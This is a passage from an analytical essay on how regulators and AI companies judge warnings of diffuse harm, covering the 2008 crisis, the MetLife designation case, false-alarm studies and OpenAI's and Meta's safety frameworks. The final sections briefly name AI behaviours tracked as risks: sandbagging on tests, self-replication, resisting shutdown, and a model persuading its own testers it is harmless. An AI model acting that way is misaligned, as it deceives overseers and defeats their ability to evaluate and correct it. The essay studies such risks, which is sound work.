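Kohn described the same financial system as Rajan and reached the opposite conclusion about whether it was safer. He did not object that Rajan had been vague. They could have made progress by finding out who would bear the losses if many borrowers defaulted at once. The answer was much worse than Kohn expected, because banks had kept much of the risk they seemed to have sold.

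In November 2008 the Queen visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question and sent her a letter the following July, *The Global Financial Crisis*. In it, Besley and Hennessy (2009) reported that many people had foreseen a crisis but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England had both issued warnings. One big bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but people examining particular loans and investments found it hard to see the danger to the whole system. Besley and Hennessy blamed a "failure of the collective imagination".

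Not everybody accepted this answer. A columnist in Business Standard rejected the claim that many had foreseen the crisis as plainly wrong, and counted only two public warnings. The total depends on what counts as a warning. Borio described a mechanism and Rajan a danger, but neither predicted a crash in 2008. Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) blamed the economics profession for becoming arrogant and closed-minded, which would explain Rajan's reception better than a lack of imagination does.

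The warnings seem to have failed even though they described a pathway to crisis. Rajan had explained who would take which risks, why they would take them and how the trouble would spread. He and the other forecasters could not name the first bank to fail or give a date, and anyone who had guessed in 2005 would probably have been wrong. But there is little sign that people rejected Rajan's warning because it lacked these details.

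The demand for an actor may have done more harm by shaping how governments organised supervision. An inspector responsible for one bank had no obvious place to report a danger that ten banks created together. According to a second letter from Besley and Hennessy, Britain's financial regulator had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business, while the Bank of England concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability. The Treasury was supposed to coordinate this work but failed to. Institutions can neglect a diffuse harm in this way without anyone having considered and rejected it.

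This is better evidence of screening bias than anything in the history of climate change, but there is another possible explanation. To act on Rajan's warning, supervisors would have had to restrain profitable banks during a boom, when the usual measures of risk looked reassuring. They might have been just as reluctant to restrain one very large and popular bank.

### Measuring one firm's contribution

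Banks commonly measured their own risk by "value at risk", or VaR. If a bank's daily VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it should lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. With X for the loss, VaR is the amount for which

Pr(X ≤ VaR) = 0.99.

This figure describes one bank and gives no indication of what its troubles would do to others. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, therefore calculated the VaR of the whole financial system twice, once for times when a particular firm is in distress and once for times when that firm is in its median state. The difference is the firm's measured contribution to systemic risk:

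ΔCoVaR = VaR(system, given that the firm is in distress) − VaR(system, given that the firm is in its median state).

Suppose two insurers each have a VaR of $10 billion, and the system's VaR is $200 billion when both are in their median state. If the system's VaR rises to $350 billion when insurer A is in distress, but only to $210 billion when insurer B is, then A's contribution is $150 billion and B's is $10 billion. A supervisor who looked only at each insurer's own VaR would treat them the same.

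ΔCoVaR also captures the risk from a group of small firms that behave in the same way. Each of the ten banks in the fire sale caused only a small part of the damage by the but-for test. But whenever one of them is in distress, the other nine are too, so each has a high ΔCoVaR relative to its size. Splitting a dangerous bank into ten identical small ones would not lower ΔCoVaR in percentage terms. The measure therefore avoids the bias that comes from screening pathways one at a time.

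But ΔCoVaR measures association, not causation. A firm may score highly because its failure would hurt others, or only because the same event would hurt them all, so a high score is a good reason to investigate a firm but a poor basis for blaming it. Supervisors also can't add up the ten banks' scores to find the total danger, because they would count the same crash ten times.

The measure is also hard to estimate before a crisis. Extreme losses are rare, so the estimates make the system look safe after several good years and jump once a crisis begins. Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that rules based on current estimates would be lax in a boom and strict in a crisis. The ten banks had to sell because the rules were strict in a crisis.

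Adrian and Brunnermeier addressed this by predicting future ΔCoVaR from what supervisors can observe during a boom, such as how much firms have borrowed, how large they are, and whether they use short-term loans to buy long-term assets. They calculated that the prediction from the end of 2006 would have captured more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that occurred in the crisis. That is useful, but it may leave out nearly two thirds, and they chose the method after seeing what went wrong.

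### MetLife goes to court

After the crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators led by the Treasury secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), some observers thought gaps between agencies had prevented regulators from responding effectively, and saw the council as a way to make the agencies work together.

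The council can also "designate" a financial company that isn't a bank, such as an insurer, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision. The law allows this if either serious financial trouble at the company or the company's size, connections or mix of activities could threaten the stability of the American financial system.

In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife, a large insurer, because it concluded that trouble at the company could threaten the financial system. The council described two ways the trouble could spread. Firms and investors to which MetLife owed money could suffer losses, or MetLife might have to sell its assets quickly and drive down prices, as the ten banks did. MetLife, which had submitted more than 21,000 pages in its defence before the vote, sued over the designation.

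Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, overturned the designation in March 2016 in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She explained that the council had committed in its 2012 guidance to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it had instead assumed the distress and considered what would follow.

The council had also defined a threat as a disruption severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy, but it never estimated the losses. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, the council noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one kind of security backed by MetLife and "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate how much they would lose or how that would harm anyone else.

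MetLife also wanted the council to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets its creditors could keep if it didn't pay. The council refused, arguing that creditors might sell the collateral and push down prices. Collyer pointed out that such sales would move the danger from one pathway to the other, but the council had counted it in both without measuring it in either. She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

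The council had therefore named an actor and outlined a pathway to harm, but it lost because it had not shown how likely the trouble was or how much damage it would do. The case was an odd test of a diffuse harm because the council had to present a danger that depends on many firms as coming from one.

The ruling was also narrow. Collyer held the council to a promise in its own guidance, which it had abandoned without admitting the change. She did not decide that regulators must always estimate the chance of a disaster. She remarked that the council's emphasis on MetLife's connections would have suited the law's other ground for designation, which it had chosen not to use. A regulator who wrote different guidance, or relied on the other ground, might have been able to justify a designation with less evidence.

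### How likely the distress has to be

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* gives the main complaint of the business lobby, which supported MetLife: the council never asked how plausible it was that the company would get into trouble. This is a strong argument, because the benefit of supervising a company depends on that probability. If supervision lowers the yearly chance of failure from p₀ to p₁, and failure would cost the economy L, the expected benefit each year is

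(p₀ − p₁) × L.

Suppose that a company's failure would cause $500 billion in losses, and that supervision would halve the chance of failure and cost $500 million a year. If the annual chance of failure is 1 in 100, supervision has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion a year and is well worth the cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is only $25 million a year. A council that assumes failure can't distinguish these cases, and it could justify designating almost any large company. A company also needs a definite claim to challenge. And if designation cost billions of dollars, as MetLife alleged, it might weaken the company.

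The Financial Stability Oversight Council appealed. In its *Brief for Appellant* (2016), the council argued that the law allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that it had never promised to estimate the likelihood of distress. It had earlier told MetLife that a requirement to do so would be "unduly high and falsely precise".

AIG, the insurer that the American government rescued in 2008, shows why the council had a point. In 2006 AIG had an excellent credit rating, and a regulator who used market prices to estimate its chance of failure would have found it tiny. Such estimates are least reliable during a boom, when supervisors have the best opportunity to act. That is a reason to treat a low estimate with caution, but it doesn't justify refusing to make one. A council could publish a range, or estimate the chance that a company would fail if a crisis had already begun.

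The government dropped the appeal in 2018, under a new president, so no higher court decided the matter.

### Changing the rules after MetLife

The council has since rewritten its approach twice and proposed a third version, moving back and forth on the points that Collyer raised:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the council starts | Individual companies | Activities across markets | Wherever the risk comes from | Activities across markets |
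| Does it assess how likely distress is? | Disputed in *MetLife* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it weigh costs and benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How bad must the threat be? | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage | Substantial impairment of the system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage |

The 2019 version adopted most of what MetLife had asked for. The Financial Stability Oversight Council reversed course in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) because it believed it could respond to threats better if it did not have to address activities first.

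After another change of president, Treasury staff presented possible revisions to the council on 11 December 2025, according to Reg Report's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). SEC chair Paul Atkins, a member of the council, said that designation had been misguided from the start and could become a weapon for an activist council. In March 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would largely restore the 2019 version (law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). It also proposed an "off-ramp" that would give a company or its regulators a chance to fix a problem before the council designates the company (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

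The council's proposal in the Federal Register (2026) deals sensibly with part of the AIG problem. The council would assess a company's chance of distress assuming that the financial industry was already under stress and the economy was weak. Because financial failures are so hard to predict, it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely.

The council also proposed removing "destabilizing activities" from its list of vulnerabilities because it considered the term poorly defined and circular. This is the usual complaint about vague threat models, and it seems fair here, since calling an activity destabilizing does not explain how it causes instability. When examining activities, the council would instead ask what could trigger a problem, how it would spread, what it would do to the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the economy. Answering these questions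 requires describing a pathway to harm but not identifying a culprit, and all four could be answered for the fire sale.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the change as a way to look at practices across markets before singling out firms. That approach fits the fire-sale example, in which designating any one of the ten banks would have achieved very little. The council would also apply a lower standard to activities, which need only threaten "significant" damage, than to companies, which must threaten "severe" damage before the council can designate them. A regulator can therefore use a strict standard for accusing one firm and a more lenient one for investigating a diffuse harm.

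The weakness of this approach is that the council has less power over activities than over companies. It expects to act mostly by sharing information informally, and its formal recommendations to other regulators are not binding. It could ask an agency to explain in writing how it planned to address a risk, but if the agency did too little, the council might have to fall back on designating companies one at a time.

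The council was still working on the final guidance in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the council's September meeting, does not mention the guidance. The 2023 rules remain in place until the council replaces them.

Whichever rules the council adopts, the standard of proof may matter less than those arguing over it think. Relaxing the demand for concreteness in November 2023 did not by itself lead to more designations. The council no longer had to assess the likelihood of distress or weigh the costs, but MetLife remained the last company it had designated, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The council may have found no company dangerous enough, feared another lawsuit, or lacked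 the will to act.

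## How often warnings of diffuse harm proved false

The warnings about tobacco, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis are studied because they proved right, so they can't show how reliable such warnings usually are. Suppose that scientists raise 100 alarms about slow, widespread harms and that 20 prove correct. A historian who studies only those 20 will find that every warning was sound and every delay a mistake, even though officials would have been right to delay acting on the other 80 or to dismiss them.

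The same problem affects a well-known collection of case studies, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chemicals that destroy ozone, and in every case a warning went unheeded. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had acted against a harm that did not exist, but no suitable examples emerged.

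Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, made the opposite selection. Green gathered 71 proposed analogies to the alarm about global warming and kept 26. Each involved a forecast of human catastrophe, support from experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. He judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and that governments had acted in 23 cases and done harm in 20. If only one alarm in ten were sound, the chance of drawing 26 at random without finding a sound one would be

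0.9²⁶ ≈ 6%.

If half of such alarms were sound, the chance that all the ones Green examined would prove false would be about 1 in 67 million. Either such alarms are almost never right, or Green chose or judged the cases badly.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had worked for years on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, found errors in the judging. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) pointed out that Green and his collaborator Scott Armstrong had scored the radon warning as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Most experts think radon causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States.

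### Thirty-one warnings, decades later

A list made before the answers were known is a fairer place to start. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book on public controversies over technology. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later checked 31 of its health warnings, all raised between 1948 and 1971, against decades of further research. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book, 18 (58%) were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, the underlying rate of valid warnings could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

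Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished the two groups. Valid warnings were more likely than false ones to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from officials or campaigners, and to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. Heavy publicity did not distinguish the groups. A funder could screen warnings by their source without asking whether the harm has a culprit. But both signs are only rough guides. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was not a research scientist, and she wrote soon after a false alarm about contaminated cranberries.

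Lawless's list contains only worries that had already become public controversies. Scientists and editors had presumably discarded many others by then. People who ask for AI threat models see worries at an earlier stage, when probably fewer than 58% of them are sound.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious suspected harm before anyone has proved it. Critics say this leads to rules against imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such rules in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner presented the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons*.

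They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. They then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific panels, or of national agencies and journal articles where no recent international review existed. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if an authority had taken action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

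| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The last two concerned outbreaks, which are identifiable events, so only the saccharin and food irradiation cases clearly involved warnings of diffuse harm. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

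The 88 cases were warnings that someone had alleged were false, not a sample of all warnings, so 4 in 88 is not a rate of false alarms. Most came from a few works by sceptics and by Mazur, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Writers looking for exaggerated scares should find more than the usual share of false ones, so it counts against them that their lists included ozone depletion, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the judges were not obviously neutral either. They were writing for the European Environment Agency, which defends precaution, and the same volume includes a chapter, *More or less precaution?*, that attributes opposition partly to vested interests.

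The share of false alarms also depends on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them turned out to be real risks, 4 of the 64 cases classed as real, undecided or false would be false alarms, or 6%. If none did, 36 would be, or 56%. Many may stay undecided, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

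Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the reviewers had been too quick to call a risk real. In his view, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and reported associations as proven causes, so even a nonexistent risk could be classified as real. A real risk may also be much smaller than the warning suggested. For example, Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but a federal programme reported in 1996 that most forest ecosystems were not known to be affected.

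Their definition also excludes some clear false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link and ten of the original authors withdrew their support, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner did not count this case as a false positive because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but the scare was still a false alarm, so the count of four is a minimum.

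One explanation they suggest for the low number of false positives is that regulators already try hard to avoid them, and that courts and procedures slow regulators down further. This weakens their conclusion, because if strict standards explain the low count, regulators who relaxed them could expect to make more mistakes.

It can also be hard to tell whether a warning was false when people acted on it, because their action may have prevented the harm. Swine flu was an unusually clear case. The vaccination campaign can't have stopped the virus, because only 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

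### Saccharin had a pathway

Americans had used saccharin in drinks for 60 years when a Canadian study confirmed two earlier findings that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. In April 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning it as a food additive, mainly in diet drinks. A public outcry followed, and in November Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002, *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin*).

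This warning met the concreteness requirement better than most because it involved a known substance, a particular organ and tumours that pathologists could count. The human evidence was less clear. A Canadian study published in 1977 found that men who had used artificial sweeteners had 1.6 times the usual odds of bladder cancer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.4). Among men who had used the most saccharin for the longest, the ratio was 5.3, but that was based on ten men with cancer and two without (interval 1.1 to 50.1). In 1980 an American study of 3,010 patients found ratios of 0.99 for men and 1.07 for women, which is close to no effect. Some groups in that study had higher risks, such as men who smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, but these did not match the groups at risk in Canada.

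The mistake was to assume that saccharin would cause cancer in humans by the same pathway as in rats. The rats developed tumours when saccharin made up at least 1% to 3% of their diet from around birth. In 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that these doses had produced a deposit in the rats' urine that damaged the bladder, and that human urine is too different for the same thing to happen. Krowech and colleagues considered this explanation the leading hypothesis, but not established.

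The American government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, after two review groups voted for removal by 7 to 3 and 6 to 2 and a third voted against it by 4 to 3. In *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, the director of CSPI, a consumer group, called the decision a serious mistake. The scientific dispute has since largely ended. *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts* (2024), by EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, reports agreement that the tumours linked to saccharin are specific to male rats. It raised the acceptable daily intake to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is above even the highest estimates of what Europeans consume.

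Asking for a pathway would not have prevented the false alarm over saccharin, because the proposed pathway was specific and had experimental support but did not apply to people. The damage was limited because Congress had required a label instead of a ban. Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute responsible for the list, defended the original listing as "a prudent, protective step" in the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

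### Power lines never had one

Since the late 1970s some people have worried that electrical wiring causes cancer, mainly that magnetic fields from power lines cause leukaemia in children. *Risk Factors for Childhood Leukemia* counts more than 40 studies of people but reports no plausible mechanism, and experiments on cells and animals have not confirmed the association.

The association between magnetic fields and childhood cancer is fairly consistent but weak. *Exposure to Extremely Low-Frequency Magnetic Fields in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes an analysis from 2000 in which children with an average exposure of at least 0.4 microtesla had twice the risk of children with very low exposure (confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). A later analysis of studies from 2000 to 2010 found 1.44 times the risk at 0.3 microtesla or more (0.88 to 2.36), which is compatible with no effect. *Exposure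 to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields and childhood cancer* (Seomun, Lee and Park, 2021) pooled 30 studies and found odds ratios of 1.26 at 0.2 microtesla, 1.22 at 0.3 and 1.72 at 0.4.

British data add to the doubt. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford II* reports a raised risk among children born within 600 metres of a high-voltage line. This finding does not fit the other evidence on magnetic fields. The increase was significant in the 1960s and 1970s but disappeared in later decades. Something else about living near power lines may have changed, such as who lived there.

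Experts still describe the evidence differently. Gelman's impression was that the consensus is no effect, and Mazur says research does not support a noticeable increase in leukaemia. Hansen and Tickner class electromagnetic fields as an undecided case. The EU's scientific committee on health and environmental risks (SCHEER, 2024) rates the evidence from studies of people as weak to moderate. The *International study of childhood leukemia in residences near electrical transformer rooms* (2024) found only weak evidence of a higher risk, but it had too few cases to rule out an effect as large as the one in the power-line studies.

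Early evidence against smoking also lacked a mechanism, but the association was much too strong for a hidden cause to explain easily. By Cornfield's reasoning, the relative risk of 1.44 for children near power lines is far easier to explain away. If 20% of other children were exposed to some hidden cause, exposure among 29% of the children near power lines could be enough to produce it. The lack of a mechanism therefore counts much more against the power-line warning than it did against the cigarette warning.

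Even if the harm were real, it would be small. If 1% of children live with fields this strong, and the fields multiply their risk by 1.44, they would account for about 4 in every 1,000 cases of childhood leukaemia. That would be terrible for the families, but it would not justify rebuilding a country's electricity network.

Some researchers think epidemiologists produce too many warnings of this kind. Boffetta and colleagues argued in 2008 that their field is particularly prone to false positives. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* answers that they gave few examples and ignored the false negatives that the same research can produce.

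### What false alarms cost

Critics of precaution are right that mistaken action can do damage. Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and a loss of credibility that makes it harder for regulators to deal with the next risk. The swine flu vaccination campaign also injured people. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. By mid-December 1976, officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

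Precaution against one harm can also cause another. In the late 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve meat but can form carcinogens. A ban might have increased botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical. Nitrite residues eventually fell to about a fifth of their earlier level, and the protection against botulism did not weaken.

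In *Technopanics*, Thierer (2013) extends the criticism to information technology, where he thinks people too often appeal to fear to win support for regulation. His remedies include looking for less restrictive measures and evaluating actual outcomes, both of which supporters of precaution could accept.

Hansen and Tickner reply that false positives can bring benefits, such as the disease surveillance system that the United States set up after the swine flu scare. But a government could pay for surveillance without vaccinating 40 million people. A better reply, from the European Environment Agency's first volume, is that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of inaction are less tangible and more widely spread. A company that loses sales to an unnecessary ban will complain, but people who fall ill for lack of a necessary one may never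 find out why. Officials who want to avoid complaints will therefore tend to neglect diffuse harms, even if they judge the evidence fairly.

### When to act on a warning

Both kinds of mistake fit into one rule. Acting on a warning is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C/L,

where p is the probability that the warning is right, L is the loss that action would avoid, and C is the cost of acting, including any new harm it causes.

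Suppose banning a product would cost $1 billion and prevent all the harm that a warning predicts. If that harm would cost $2 billion, the ban is worthwhile only if the warning is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm would cost $100 billion, a probability just above 1% is enough.

Monitoring is cheaper, but it prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the results. Suppose a monitoring programme costs $10 million and would detect a real harm after half the damage had occurred, when the government would impose the ban. For a $10 billion harm, this would save $5 billion in damage at a cost of $1 billion for the ban, so monitoring is worthwhile if

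p × $4 billion > $10 million, or p > 0.25%.

| Loss if the harm is real | Probability needed for an immediate ban | Probability needed for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | Never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 10% | 0.25% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0.02% |

Monitoring the $2 billion harm is pointless because, by the time anyone detected it, the ban would cost as much as it saved.

The option of monitoring also raises the standard for an immediate ban. With a $10 billion harm, the expected gain in billions of dollars is 10p − 1 from banning the product now and 4p − 0.01 from monitoring it first. Banning it now is the better choice only if p is above 16.5%, compared with 10% if monitoring weren't an option. If p is between 0.25% and 16.5%, the government should monitor.

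These figures assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. If it reported a harm in 5% of cases where none existed, and each error led to a ban, the probability needed to justify monitoring would rise from 0.25% to about 1.5%. *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, a paper on power lines and leukaemia, compares early studies to medical screening tests, which often give false positives, and calls for further evidence, ideally from more than one source.

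In 1976 one of the US government's vaccine advisers proposed producing the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long. If they were right, vaccination would have prevented less harm had an epidemic come. But the virus did not return, so storing the vaccine would have avoided the injuries from vaccination.

The rule requires a probability, a loss and a cost, none of which depends on identifying a culprit, so it treats discrete and diffuse harms alike when their figures are the same. Acting on every warning can be worthwhile even if most are wrong. If only three in every 103 were sound, the benefits would still cover the costs if each sound warning saved at least 35 times the cost of acting on a single warning.

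The rule is least helpful when the claimed loss is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion, the same $1 billion ban would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.001%, and nobody can say whether a vaguely described harm is more or less likely than that. An advocate could justify almost any ban by claiming a large enough loss. The same claims could justify monitoring, and although one programme might cost only $10 million, 1,000 of them would cost $10 billion. A funder would still have to choose among them, and could reasonably begin by asking each advocate for a rough account of how the harm would happen.

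## What AI safety frameworks, the EU code and risk catalogues include

A funder who asks for a rough account of how a harm would happen still has to decide what counts as an adequate one. Some AI companies have published rules for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how OpenAI chooses which capabilities to test before it releases a model, and which safeguards it requires if a model has them. A capability becomes a "tracked category", the highest priority, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

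| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without advanced AI, using tools such as those of 2021 |
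| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it |

OpenAI's plausibility criterion is the same as the pathway demand. Its measurability criterion is a narrower version of the observable demand, because OpenAI must be able to measure the danger by testing a model. Statisticians can measure unemployment, but no test of a model before its release will show how many people will lose their jobs.

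None of the criteria requires identifying who or what would cause the harm. OpenAI considers that later, when it chooses safeguards, by looking at two main ways a harm could happen: a malicious user exploits the model, or a misaligned model causes the harm by itself. An engineer who worked through only these two cases would have no reason to look for a harm that builds up while well-behaved models do what ordinary people ask.

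Casper and colleagues criticised the demand for proof of past damage. OpenAI doesn't make this demand, and it accepts that some harms may need safeguards even though they have never happened.

Three capabilities met the criteria in April 2025: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI placed five more, which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, in "research categories". One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Another is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and resist being shut down. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for all five.

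Requiring a concrete threat model may leave the work needed to produce one without funding, a problem the research categories partly solve. The categories also show that the requirement can lower the priority of discrete risks. Self-replication has an obvious source, the model that copies itself, but OpenAI moved this risk out of the top group because the threat model for it was not mature enough. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons out, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

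### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework also covered persuasion, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his critique of the new version. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion without even making it a research category. It explained that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks do not fit the criteria, but it did not specify which criteria they fail.

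Persuasion seems to meet at least two of them. The pathway is easy to describe: a propagandist uses a model to hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of several million voters, and changes enough minds to decide an election. The risk is also arguably net new, because although propaganda is old, nobody could have afforded that many conversations in 2021.

It is less certain that the risk is measurable. Researchers can measure the capability by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. But OpenAI wants a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and researchers can't tell from a five-point shift on a questionnaire what would happen in an election, when people also hear from their friends and rival campaigns.

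Severity is hard to judge as well. A stolen election could lead to a war or only to four years of bad government. OpenAI mentioned its definition of severe harm in the sentence that excluded persuasion, so severity was probably part of the reason for the exclusion.

Mowshowitz thinks that only the last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", can explain the decision. He accepts that the criterion has a sensible purpose, because a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he objects that people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the effect. At the extreme, a model could persuade its own testers that it was not very persuasive.

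This argument is strong for a model with extraordinary powers of persuasion but much weaker for one that writes good leaflets, since opponents can write leaflets too. OpenAI could have accounted for this difference by keeping persuasion and setting a high threshold for it, as it did for cyberattacks. If the problem was that nobody had worked out the threat model, the new research categories were the obvious place for persuasion.

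When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked capabilities, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and keep investigating influence operations. It also continued to study how its models affect users' emotional well-being. But OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release when a tracked capability reaches the "high" threshold, and that requirement no longer applies to persuasion.

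Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of "unknown unknowns", which was a separate category in OpenAI's first framework. OpenAI now expects to revise its list when it learns of a new danger. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave too little weight to problems missing from a list, even when the list ended with a branch for all other problems. Removing OpenAI's category is unlikely to help, but keeping it would have done little good unless somebody had the job of finding out what belonged in it.

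### Manipulation comes back

Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had not changed its mind about the five criteria, and its announcement described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

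For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and describes three tiers of increasing capability. It has no tiers for manipulation and is still developing a way to assess that risk. It calls this approach exploratory, but it published tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too.

OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for an influence campaign, because a message may look innocent unless someone notices that 10,000 accounts are sending versions of it. Relying on monitoring also means that OpenAI has not specified how manipulative a model would have to be for the company to hold it back.

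OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unplanned harm would fit these examples badly, for instance if chatbots gradually made millions of users more suspicious of their neighbours.

The new document also sets a numerical threshold that can exclude diffuse harms. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from "a single incident". California's law uses the same condition. If an AI system's bad advice caused a factory fire that killed 51 people, those deaths would count. If similar advice led 5,100 people to ignore symptoms of a treatable illness and die at home over the course of a year, then on a strict reading none of the deaths would count, because no single incident killed more than one person.

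OpenAI could still include the 5,100 deaths, because it gives the test as one example of severe harm. But the test contains the only number in the definition, and a company deciding what it must report has good reason to rely on it. The Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold but no such condition, so thousands of separate deaths could qualify as severe there, though they might not meet the speed criterion.

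OpenAI found that a forthcoming model might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would extend its Preparedness Framework. The additions it described were better monitoring, alignment and security for its own models, none of which has much to do with diffuse harms.

### Meta and the scammers

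OpenAI based its criteria partly on those of Meta (2025), whose first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's four criteria required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta had no separate criterion for measurability, but it counted a risk as plausible only if its experts could define a scenario for it that they could simulate. Meta thought one advantage of this approach was that it could concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of spreading its efforts over many theoretical ones.

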